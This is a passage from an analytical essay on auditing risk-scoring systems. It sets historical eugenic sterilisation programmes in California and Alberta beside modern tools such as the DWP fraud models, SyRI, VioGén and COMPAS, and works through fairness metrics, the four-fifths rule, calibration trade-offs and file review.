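The department's statements about bias have varied. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, it said its checks on a group of fraud models had found no "areas of concern" and promised to publish the results in summer 2024. But Tech Monitor reports that officials admitted to MPs that there was bias in an AI system for finding fraud, and explained that it was still at an early stage of learning. When the committee criticised the department in January 2025, the department replied that there was "nothing to worry" about, according to The Stack. The department did agree to publish more analysis of bias.

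The Department for Work and Pensions defends the model for advances mainly by pointing to its results. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) summarises a letter in which Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told the committee that estimated fraud in advances had gone from £20–85 million in 2021/22 to £0–60 million in 2024/25. These ranges overlap between £20 million and £60 million, so fraud may not have fallen at all. Even if fraud did fall, that would not show how many honest applicants the model delayed, or who they were.

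The department is now testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that staff would still make all the decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a "targeted case review" checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount. It can uncover an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud.

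This definition affects what the department discloses. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, and for the rates by protected characteristic, which would include sex, race and disability. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer would also be true if a model picked claims for review, because a review is officially a check on accuracy, even though it can lead to a fraud inquiry.

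A review can be a serious burden for a claimant, whatever its official purpose. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reports on a woman whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. The article does not establish that a computer chose her, but her case suggests that an audit should count how often each person is reviewed as well as how many people are, because a yearly selection rate is the same whether a claimant is reviewed once or four times.

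Outsiders cannot make that count. Amnesty says the department's systems are almost entirely hidden from the public, and that most of the available information comes from freedom-of-information requests. The department's privacy charter gives only a broad list of what its profiling may cover, including a person's health, interests, "reliability", behaviour and location.

### Flags on places and groups

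Some systems score places instead of people. Amnesty reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces used data to predict crime, some by individual and others by area. When officers receive a map of "high-risk" streets, everyone on those streets is more likely to be stopped, even though the system has not scored them individually.

Extra patrols raise an area's crime figures, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that predictions can amplify the effect. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, and ordinary patrols record 100 in each. If the police double the patrols in the first district and record 200 offences there, its official crime figure will be twice that of the second, although both had the same number of offences. The new figures seem to justify the extra patrols, so the police may keep them in place. The effect can then spread to people's personal records.

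An offender in the first district now has a 20% chance of getting a police record for an offence, compared with 10% in the second. If a score for individuals later uses police records, people from the first district will get higher scores for the same conduct. According to Amnesty, British forces also share their predictions and related data with probation services, councils and the DWP, so the consequences may extend beyond policing. An auditor who examined only the individual score would find a genuine police record in each file and might never learn that a map had made that record more likely.

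The Dutch police ran an experiment in Roermond that used sensors to observe passing cars and flagged patterns that the police linked with travelling gangs of thieves. Amnesty found in 2020 that the system discriminated against people from Eastern Europe. The police could check a Romanian family on a shopping trip because of what other people with similar number plates had supposedly done.

The Netherlands also had a system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), that combined both kinds of flag. Authorities chose a neighbourhood, usually a poor one, and linked government records on its residents' work, benefits, taxes and housing. The software then listed addresses where fraud seemed more likely. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) records that civil rights organisations sued the state over SyRI. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life,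 partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

Whom SyRI could flag depended largely on which neighbourhood was chosen. Residents of a wealthy district could not appear on the list, however irregular their tax returns, just as Utah's sterilisation law did not apply to anyone outside certain institutions. Comparing flagged and unflagged addresses within the chosen neighbourhood would have missed this, because everyone compared was already under suspicion.

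### When the danger is a missing flag

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer 35 questions, and the program estimates the risk of further violence. A woman with a high score gets more protection, so the worst mistake is scoring her too low.

Amnesty cites evaluations that found VioGén's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, to be between 0.65 and 0.8. This means that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who was not between 65% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But according to a leaked document from Spain's judicial council, 15 women were killed in 2014 after they had reported their attacker, and VioGén had rated 14 of them as low or unspecified risk.

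The 14 deaths are weaker evidence against the system than they seem, but they give no sign that it could pick out the women in most danger. An outside audit found that only 3% of women were rated as medium or high risk. If the scores had been useless for predicting murder, about 97% of the victims would still have had low ratings, and 14 of the 15 did, or 93%. The two figures come from different sources, and 15 deaths are too few for a firm conclusion.

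Allegheny County also has a model, Hello Baby, that identifies families with newborns who might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* notes that it needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. A mistaken flag does little harm, as with the hospital program that offered patients extra care.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty called on all governments to ban risk profiling in policing, social security and migration. The ban would cover systems that assess individuals, groups or places, whether they use machine learning or fixed rules, even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty wants authorities to stop using such systems now, without waiting for new laws.

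Crime and fraud are hard to measure, so agencies train their predictive models on proxies such as arrests or accidental overpayments. Amnesty International's press release *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) claims that adequate data for these predictions "does not and will never exist". Amnesty bases its scientific argument on 133 peer-reviewed publications. It also sees a parallel with early eugenicists, who treated correlations as sufficient and thought the numbers needed no interpretation. The parallel fits statisticians such as Karl Pearson better than the superintendents who chose patients for sterilisation.

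Not all of Amnesty's examples support the case against prediction. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly accused about 400,000 benefit claimants of misreporting their income, but it used fixed rules that produced false debts and did not estimate who was likely to cheat. The scheme is a strong argument against automatic accusations, but we can't infer from it whether a risk score would have found the right people.

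In Allegheny and Colorado, child protection staff treated Black and White families more equally with a score than without one. This is the best evidence against the claim that scoring is inherently discriminatory, but child protection is not among the three fields where Amnesty wants a ban. A hotline also has to choose between reports somehow, whereas a benefits office can follow Amnesty's recommendation to pick claims at random and open a fraud investigation only when there is specific evidence against someone.

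Random checks cost more for each error they find. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 4% of all claims are wrong, but 12% of the claims a model flags are wrong. An office that checks 1,000 claims would find 120 errors using the model and 40 using random selection. With the model, it would also review 880 people whose claims were correct, and if the model resembled the Swedish one, women and immigrants would be over-represented among them. With random selection, it would review 960 such people, but they would be spread evenly across all claimants. The DWP has an obvious reason to prefer the model, since it has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. Amnesty argues that a higher detection rate cannot justify treating people as suspects because they resemble others who broke the rules.

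In Spain, the proposed ban would apply to VioGén, because police use its scores to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers would then have to judge for themselves which women were in danger, and Amnesty does not show that they would miss fewer of them without the system.

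## Which audit methods would have detected the eugenic pattern?

Counting how many people officials sterilised in each group would have detected most of the disparities in the historical records. The tests that have dominated the argument about risk scores since 2016 would not have detected them. Those tests compare a score's mistakes across groups, and nobody can identify the mistakes of a programme that prevented the births of the children it made predictions about. The programmes would even have passed one popular test.

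### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The disparity ratio, one group's selection rate divided by another's, detects the pattern in both California and Alberta. Novak and colleagues found a ratio of 1.59 for Latina patients in California. In Alberta, a woman in an institution was about 2.4 times as likely as a man to be sterilised in a given year. An auditor needs only a list of operations and a count of patients to calculate such ratios, and could have calculated them while the programmes were running.

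The method works only if the auditor counts the harm. American employers have long used a variant called the four-fifths rule, which comes from the guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers now use the rule well beyond employment. But in hiring, selection is the thing people want. An auditor who carries the rule over to sterilisation might reasonably treat being spared the operation as the benefit, and then the pattern disappears, just as the gap between the housing office's tenants did:

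- sterilised in a year: 3% of one group, 4.8% of the other
- spared: 97% and 95.2%
- ratio of the shares spared = 95.2 / 97 = 0.98

The ratio of 0.98 is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so the programme passes. These figures combine two Californian studies for illustration. The 3% is the yearly rate that Kaniecki and colleagues estimated for US-born patients, and the 4.8% is that rate multiplied by Novak and colleagues' 1.59. Neither study reports the 4.8% or applies the four-fifths rule. If the auditor divided the sterilisation rates themselves, the lower rate would be 63% of the higher one, and the programme would fail.

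Counting the people spared makes the rule very lenient when the harm is rare. If 3% of one group were sterilised in a year, the rate in the other group could reach 22.4%, more than seven times as high, without the programme failing the rule. The result also depends on the length of the period. If both yearly rates in the illustration stayed constant and nobody left, 69% of one group and 55% of the other would remain unsterilised after 12 years, and the programme would narrowly fail.

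When officials harm most of the people they assess, the effect reverses. Surgeons sterilised 64% of the women and 54% of the men whom staff presented to Alberta's board. The ratio of these rates, 54% to 64%, is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio of the shares spared, 36% to 46%, is 0.78, which fails. Grekul and colleagues published the sterilisation rates but did not apply the rule to them. An auditor should therefore calculate both ratios and be suspicious of an agency that publishes only one.

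Subtracting the rates avoids this problem, because the gap in the Californian illustration is 1.8 percentage points whichever outcome the auditor counts. The drawback is that 1.8 points sounds trivial, even though it means 18 more sterilisations a year for every 1,000 patients.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official backing. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. It objected that employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. The opinion does not change the statute or end private claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the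 EEOC had sent its withdrawal plan to the White House for review. The EEOC says other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

### Pooled groups and split groups

An average over a large group can hide what happens to a smaller one inside it. Asian-born women in California's institutions had twice the sterilisation rate of US-born women, while the ratio for men was 0.95. Men made up 85% of the Asian-born people in the institutions, so they dominate any figure that combines the sexes. Kaniecki and colleagues do not calculate a combined ratio, but their published totals allow it:

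- Asian-born: 287 forms / 891 residents counted in three censuses = 0.322
- US-born: 10,909 forms / 38,812 residents = 0.281
- pooled ratio = 0.322 / 0.281 = 1.15

Weighting the two published ratios by the numbers of women and men gives a similar figure, 1.11. An auditor who saw only this figure would report a modest excess, perhaps attribute it to incomplete records, and miss that women faced double the usual rate.

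The men's ratio of 0.95 is an average of 1.31 before 1933 and 0.73 afterwards. The "Asian-born" category also combines people from five countries. In 1910, Chinese-born men were in institutions more often than US-born men, and Japanese-born men less often. The researchers could not calculate sterilisation ratios by country because the numbers were too small.

Computer scientists have met the same difficulty. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) cites a 2018 result that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness towards others. Checking every subgroup, however, soon produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor compared Asian-born and other foreign-born patients with US-born ones, separately by sex, in five periods and at nine institutions. That makes 180 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about nine would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. The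 85 Asian-born women would also be spread over 45 combinations of period and institution, an average of fewer than two in each.

It is better to choose a few ways to split the data in advance, based on what people already suspect. Sex combined with ethnic origin was an obvious choice in California, where officials worried openly about the size of Mexican families, but there was no equally good reason to single out 1933.

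### Adjusting for age and for diagnosis

Groups may differ in ways that affect selection for innocent reasons, so auditors often adjust for other facts. One method is to calculate how many people in a group officials would have selected if they had treated each category of person at the usual rate:

- expected number = sum over categories of (group members in the category × usual selection rate in that category)
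- adjusted ratio = actual number / expected number

Age matters for Asian-born patients, as it did for other immigrants, because they were older than US-born patients. At the US-born rates for each age, Asian-born patients would have had about 193 forms, but they had 283 with an age recorded. Adjusting for age therefore raises the ratio from 1.14 to 1.47. This is a rough calculation from the totals in Kaniecki and colleagues, who did not adjust for age. The adjusted ratio would fall to about 1.05 if every patient with no recorded birthplace was US-born.

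Adjusting for the diagnosis is much riskier. In Alberta, surgeons sterilised 74% of the Aboriginal people presented to the board and 60% of everyone presented, a ratio of 1.23. An auditor might object that this is unfair to the surgeons, because they needed consent for some patients and not for others. The consent conditions alone would predict 76% and 59%, so the auditor divides each actual figure by the predicted one:

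- adjusted ratio = (74 / 76) / (60 / 59) = 0.96

The adjustment removes the disparity, and the surgeons even look slightly lenient towards Aboriginal patients. But the consent condition depended on the diagnosis of "mentally defective", which doctors gave to Aboriginal patients more often than to others. The adjustment treats the diagnosis as a fact about the patient when it may have been how the discrimination happened. Grekul and colleagues report the percentages but do not calculate an adjusted ratio.

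The same adjustment only slightly reduces the gap between women and men, from 1.19 to 1.14. The board required consent about equally often for both sexes, so the consent rule cannot explain why surgeons sterilised more of the women. Adjusting for diagnosis therefore makes a programme look justified only to the extent that the disparity arose through the diagnosis.

Statisticians call this error included-variable bias. Some of the diagnoses may have been correct, and more Aboriginal patients may have had intellectual disabilities, for instance because of untreated childhood illness. The surviving figures cannot rule that out. Only an independent examination of the patients could have shown how much of the difference was real. An honest auditor would therefore publish the ratio with and without the adjustment and explain who had assigned the diagnosis.

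*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes that auditors estimate each person's risk from recorded outcomes, then compare how officials treated people from different groups with the same risk. A bank's auditor, for example, would check whether Black and White applicants equally likely to default got loans equally often. This is a good test for a bank, which knows who repaid. For sterilisation, the risk was of having "defective" children, and an auditor without recorded outcomes would have had to rely on the diagnosis.

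### Tests that need to know who was right

Most of the best-known tests of risk scores compare predictions with what later happened. They use three rates:

- false positive rate (FPR) = flagged people who did not have the outcome / everyone who did not have it
- false negative rate (FNR) = unflagged people who had the outcome / everyone who had it
- positive predictive value (PPV) = flagged people who had the outcome / everyone flagged

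An auditor can require any of these to be equal across groups. A related test, calibration, checks across the whole range of scores whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group.

None of these tests can be run on the eugenic prediction, because nobody observed the outcome. An auditor might treat the institution's diagnosis as the true outcome instead. Every patient sterilised as "feeble-minded" had that diagnosis in the file, so the audit would find no false positives and a PPV of 100% in every group. The programme would pass however careless or prejudiced the diagnoses were.

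Comparing false negative rates would have led to an even worse recommendation. When Alberta's board did not require consent, as it could choose for patients diagnosed as "mentally defective", surgeons sterilised 91% of the women and 86% of the men. An auditor who accepted the diagnosis as correct would count the remaining 9% of women and 14% of men as false negatives. To equalise those rates, the auditor would have recommended sterilising more men.

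Modern scores have a milder version of the problem. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that when a court or a lender acts on a prediction, there is no true outcome yet to compare it with. Some outcomes become known later, for people who are released or given a loan, but developers still rarely check whether a model is calibrated overall, let alone within each group.

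Equal selection rates are easier to check because doing so requires no outcome data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that both practitioners and legal frameworks use them where there is no objective truth to compare with. Sterilisation programmes had no such truth against which to check their judgements of who was "unfit".

### The COMPAS dispute

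The argument over which of these tests matters became famous through COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that it was biased against Black defendants. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

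*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind ProPublica's story. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated anyone with a score of 5 or higher as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
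| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that the score was also calibrated by race. Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different definitions of fairness.

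*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates stayed clearly unequal at a threshold of 7, which some critics preferred to the journalists' lower one. COMPAS was also badly calibrated by sex. Among defendants with scores of 8 to 10, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. ProPublica noted that Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

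"Reoffended" here means a new arrest or charge, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect policing. If so, some Black defendants listed in the table as correctly flagged behaved no worse than White defendants listed as wrongly flagged.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two findings about COMPAS were connected. Call the share of a group that has the outcome its base rate, p. Out of N people, the number correctly flagged is N × p × (1 − FNR), and the number wrongly flagged is N × (1 − p) × FPR. The second number divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, because both expressions compare wrong flags with correct ones. Rearranging gives:

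- FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR, except in extreme cases such as a score that never flags anyone wrongly.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. A program gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60% and flags the people with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, so 60% of the people flagged in each group have the outcome.

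| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 450 | 150 |
| Flagged, without it | 300 | 100 |
| Not flagged, with the outcome | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged, without it | 200 | 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 300 / 500 = 60% | 100 / 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 500 = 10% | 150 / 300 = 50% |

The program uses the same scores and threshold for everyone, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people with these two base rates, using a calibrated score with many values, and found that no threshold closed the gap.

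Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the result that does not depend on a threshold. They asked for a calibrated score that also gives people who have the outcome the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not have it. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated score, each group's average score equals its base rate, so:

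- p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This has to hold for both groups. If their base rates differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so all three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the same limit applies when the conditions hold only approximately. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software, so it would also have applied to a superintendent who estimated patients' risks in his head.

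The theorem does not excuse every gap in error rates, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. If both groups had the overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37%, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White ones. By this rough calculation, which neither ProPublica nor Chouldechova makes, the difference in base rates accounts for about three-quarters of the actual gap between 45% and 23%. If policing inflated the base rate for Black defendants, that bias would also inflate the part of the gap that looks inevitable.

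### The debate in 2026

Smola and Smola trace this conflict back before COMPAS to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and found that they could not all hold at once. They also prove that whenever two groups differ in their data, an algorithm can satisfy every fairness criterion on a finite list and still violate one that is not on the list.

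The theorem is a good reason not to call a system fair just because it has passed a checklist. It is less alarming than it sounds, because the criterion the system violates may be an odd combination of details that nobody cares about. An auditor of California's hospitals would only have needed to compare the sterilisation rates of Latina and other patients to detect the pattern.

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) found that the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV can be resolved when people can change their behaviour in response to a system. For example, a tax office could set different fines for two groups so that both cheat equally often. With equal base rates, the error rates and the PPV can then match. However, the same decision may carry a heavier penalty for one group than for the other, which many people would find less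 fair than unequal error rates. This solution would not work for eugenic predictions, because a woman could not alter her genes to avoid an operation, and much of the "conduct" that counted against girls was something others had done to them.

Choosing the audit test according to what the flag leads to is more practical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look. For detention, a false positive is a person locked up who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter more. By that reasoning, false positives should have been the main concern about sterilisation, but auditors cannot identify them from the files.

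Agencies can also produce a good result by choosing the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring records until the base rates of two groups matched. The usual measures then suggested parity. A check against data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still found a gap of about 10%. Auditors could not have detected the hiring bias from the records alone, just as they could not have detected bias in an Alberta diagnosis from the diagnosis itself.

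### Outcome tests

Suppose the police search drivers for weapons. If they search one group on weaker suspicion, they should find weapons on fewer of the people they search. An outcome test compares these success rates:

- hit rate = people acted on who had the outcome / everyone acted on

This test calculates the PPV and uses it to judge the officials' standard of evidence. COMPAS passes because flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged White defendants.

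The test has a well-known flaw called infra-marginality. Suppose officers search everyone whose chance of carrying a weapon is above 10%. In one group, everyone above that line has a 15% chance. In the other, half have a 15% chance and half a 75% chance. The hit rates will be 15% and 45%, which looks like discrimination against the first group, although the officers applied the same standard to both. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* avoids this flaw by comparing people at the same level of risk.

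An outcome test is impossible for sterilised patients, because the prediction was about children they could no longer have. Tracing the children of people whom Alberta's board approved for sterilisation but who were never sterilised would have worked worst for Aboriginal people, who most needed the test. Few Aboriginal patients had been able to refuse, so few were approved but not sterilised. The published percentages imply about 75, compared with about 480 people of Eastern European origin, though Grekul and colleagues do not give these estimates.

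### Comparing institutions

If similar patients have very different chances of an operation at different hospitals, something other than the patients must explain it. The calculation is another ratio:

- ratio between institutions = selection rate at one institution / selection rate at a comparable one

Kaniecki and colleagues published totals that can be used to compare the rates at which California hospitals sent sterilisation forms, though they did not calculate these rates. For every 100 residents counted in the three censuses, Patton sent 35 forms, Stockton 34, Norwalk 20, Napa 18, Agnews 11 and Mendocino 7. All six were hospitals for the mentally ill. Stockton's rate was 3.2 times that of Agnews, a ratio twice as large as the one between Latina and other women. The figures leave out forms with no recorded birthplace, which may have been more common at some hospitals than at others.

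The hospital also mattered more than the patient's origin. Asian-born patients had 48 forms per 100 residents at Stockton and 10 at Agnews, although the Agnews figure is based on only nine people. Stockton housed 30% of the Asian-born patients but only 13% of the US-born. Across the hospitals for the mentally ill, Asian-born patients had 1.28 times the US-born rate. Applying each hospital's US-born rate to its own Asian-born patients reduces the ratio to 1.19, so about a third of the excess was due to which hospital they were in. Many probably went to Stockton because they lived nearby, so officials need not have intended this part of the excess.

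Comparing institutions also exposes weak records. Stockton has 2,927 forms with a recorded birthplace from 1920 to 1945, but the state recorded only 2,669 operations there up to 1950. Either some of these patients were never sterilised or the hospital did not report all its operations.

The same comparison can be made between whole jurisdictions. Alberta and British Columbia had similar laws and populations of similar size, but Alberta sterilised about ten times as many people. In the 1930s Alberta's yearly rate was 9.05 per 100,000 residents, in line with the most active American states. By the 1960s it was still 6.56, while the rate for the United States as a whole had fallen to 0.26. Anyone comparing these figures in 1965 would have had reason to ask whether Alberta's doctors knew something that doctors elsewhere did not.

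Comparing institutions with each other can miss a prejudice they all share. If all California's superintendents had sterilised Latina patients at 1.59 times the rate of other women, and had otherwise run identical programmes, no hospital would have stood out. Auditors also need to compare groups within institutions, as Novak and colleagues' model did.

### Reading the files

None of the ratios so far can tell an auditor why officials chose a particular person. For that, someone has to read the files and check whether the recorded facts meet the legal criteria:

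- failure rate = files that do not support the decision / files reviewed

File review would have detected much of the pattern in Alberta. Grekul and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Park and Radford read 321 case files from the province. Health professionals had often justified sterilisation by a patient's social characteristics instead of the mental health grounds that the law required. This is direct evidence that the diagnosis was measuring something other than mental health, and counts could not have provided it.

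The reviewer can read a random sample of files instead of all of them. If 100 files chosen at random contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3% (a standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of files). This works only if the files survive and the reviewer, rather than an admirer of the programme such as Laughlin, chooses the sample.

Complete paperwork can also mislead an auditor. In September 1955 Alberta's board discussed a new admission form at the Red Deer training school that asked parents to consent to sterilisation when they handed over their child, even if the child might never fall under the sterilisation law. A later reviewer would find a signed consent in the file, but the form could not show whether the parents believed the school would take their child without it.

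### Asking the people affected

Interviews are the best way to find out whether patients were pressured into the operation. Willie Mallory's account of her examination and Carrie Buck's account of being raped are missing from the official case against them. An interviewer can ask what staff said would happen if the patient refused, and whether anyone explained the operation.

Some patients did not know they had been sterilised, so they could not have told an interviewer. Grekul and colleagues think superintendents in Alberta, who were free to keep silent, probably never discussed some of the operations with patients or parents. An audit based only on interviews would have counted those patients as unharmed.

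People who come forward also differ from those who do not, so their stories cannot establish how common an abuse was. Interviewing patients chosen at random from a hospital's list of operations would largely solve this. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen patients reported pressure, the true share would lie between roughly 40% and 60%. Auditors could use the list to identify which patients had been sterilised and the interviews to learn how staff had obtained their agreement.

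### The methods side by side

| Method | Historical figures | Would it have detected the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio, counting people sterilised | Latina patients in California: 1.59 | Yes |
| Four-fifths rule, counting people spared | Two Californian studies combined: 0.98 | No |
| Ratio for women and men pooled | Asian-born patients: about 1.1 | Barely |
| Ratio for women and men separately | Asian-born women 2.00, men 0.95 | Yes, for women |
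| Adjustment for age | Asian-born patients: 1.14 becomes 1.47 | Yes, if missing birthplaces do not distort it |
| Adjustment for consent rules that depended on diagnosis | Aboriginal patients in Alberta: 1.23 becomes 0.96 | No |
| Stage-by-stage audit | Women in Alberta: 2.0 at presentation, about 1 at the board, 1.2 afterwards | Yes, and it locates the disparity |
| Error rates and calibration, judged by future children | None | Cannot be run |
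| Error rates, with the diagnosis as truth | No false positives in any group | No: the programme passes by construction |
| Outcome test | About 1,900 people in Alberta approved but not sterilised | Not for sterilised patients |
| Comparison between institutions | Stockton's rate 3.2 times that of Agnews | Yes for arbitrary selection, no for a prejudice all hospitals shared |
| Review of individual files | 321 files in Alberta | Yes for weak grounds, seldom for pressure |
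| Interviews | Individual accounts, such as those of Mallory and Buck | Yes for pressure, but only a random sample shows how common it was |

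## Where does automated scoring differ from selection by officials?

An auditor can rerun a computer model on altered cases, so unfair targeting is easier to prove in a model than in an official's judgement. But the auditor needs the model and its data, and agencies often refuse to hand them over. A model that every office shares also removes the local differences that made eugenic selection look arbitrary. The two methods overlap, because eugenic officials also used test scores and standard forms, and staff today still decide what to do about most flags.

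### Changing one detail

If an investigator had asked Fred Butler whether he would have sterilised a certain patient at Sonoma had her family been rich, he might have lied, or he might not have known. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is the main difficulty in proving that people discriminate, and that software can largely remove it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who wrote the article with the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, had also worked on the theorem about calibrated scores.

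"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the "trainer", a program that searches past cases for patterns, from the "screener" it produces, a formula that scores new people. Once the designers have chosen the past cases, the outcome to predict, the permitted inputs and the training method, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. An auditor who has all of these can trace a gap between groups to a particular choice, or conclude that the groups already differed. The auditor can also change one detail of an invented person and compare the scores, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. Auditors have to run the model to learn what it will do, because reading the code isn't enough.

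Designers also have to state their aim precisely enough to program it, which California's superintendents never did. Wellerstein sorts the superintendents' reasons into four kinds: treating the patient, preventing another breakdown after childbirth, keeping people they thought unfit from becoming parents, and making hereditary illness rarer. The state seems to have approved requests on any of these grounds, so disproving the claim about heredity still left three other grounds for sterilisation. In Allegheny County, by contrast, anyone can learn that the model predicts removal from home and ask whether that is a good measure of harm.

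Publishing the label a system predicts makes a badly chosen target easier to find, but it doesn't show how fairly the system works. The Dutch government presented its childcare benefit model as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scoring, as O'Sullivan (2026) notes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, but the model still used nationality as an input.

All this depends on what the agency keeps. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store the training data and every other component of a model. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems are retrained so often that nobody can reconstruct the version that scored a particular person. The Dutch childcare model, which adjusted itself as new results came in, may have had this problem.

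A complete data file can still be a poor record of what officials saw. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores on a risk form that more than 30 American states had adopted with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in. The scores often did not match the notes. Superintendents in California sometimes recorded whatever diagnosis would get a sterilisation request approved, and a model trained on their files would have learned from those diagnoses.

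### Secrecy and proxies

Outsiders can rerun a model only if they can get hold of it. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes fraud detection systems in welfare as "black boxes" that are largely unaccountable to the people they affect. In Britain, the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was still calling on departments to be open about such tools five years after the Department for Work and Pensions launched its Universal Credit model, Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

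Secrecy was a problem with officials too. Researchers could study California's sterilisation forms in bulk only after Stern came across the microfilm in 2007. But a court that orders disclosure of a model can have an expert test it on thousands of cases, whereas a superintendent under oath can give only his own account of his reasons.

Proxies are a harder problem because the test of changing one detail can miss them. If a model does not use race as an input, an auditor cannot change that input, and one who stopped there would pass the model. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may still use something correlated with race.

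Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, measured this effect for bail in New York City. They built a conventional score from common inputs such as criminal history and the current charge. The score was 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. Much of this disparity arose because Black defendants more often had past convictions than white defendants who posed the same risk. Adjusting each input to remove its racial gap eliminated the disparity in scores and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%, but required data on race.

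To make the comparison, Arnold and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. This was possible because the city assigned cases almost at random to judges, some of whom released more defendants than others. They extrapolated from the more lenient judges' results to what would have happened if a judge had released nearly everyone. If a single model with a fixed threshold had made every decision, there would have been no differences in leniency to extrapolate from.

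### One standard for every office

Eugenic selection was also inconsistent in a way that made arbitrary standards easier to detect. Stockton sent sterilisation forms at 3.2 times the rate of Agnews, a similar hospital. Mendocino had nine superintendents in about forty years, and Wellerstein thinks its low numbers may simply reflect the lack of a steady policy. If all the hospitals had used one model and one threshold, patients with identical files would have received the same recommendation at every hospital, but comparing hospitals would no longer have exposed an arbitrary standard.

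In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when offices share a model, because outcomes then depend directly on one ranking, while many different models interact in complicated ways. This is true for someone who already suspects the model and can examine it. An outsider who sees only the results has less evidence, because no office's results stand out from the others.

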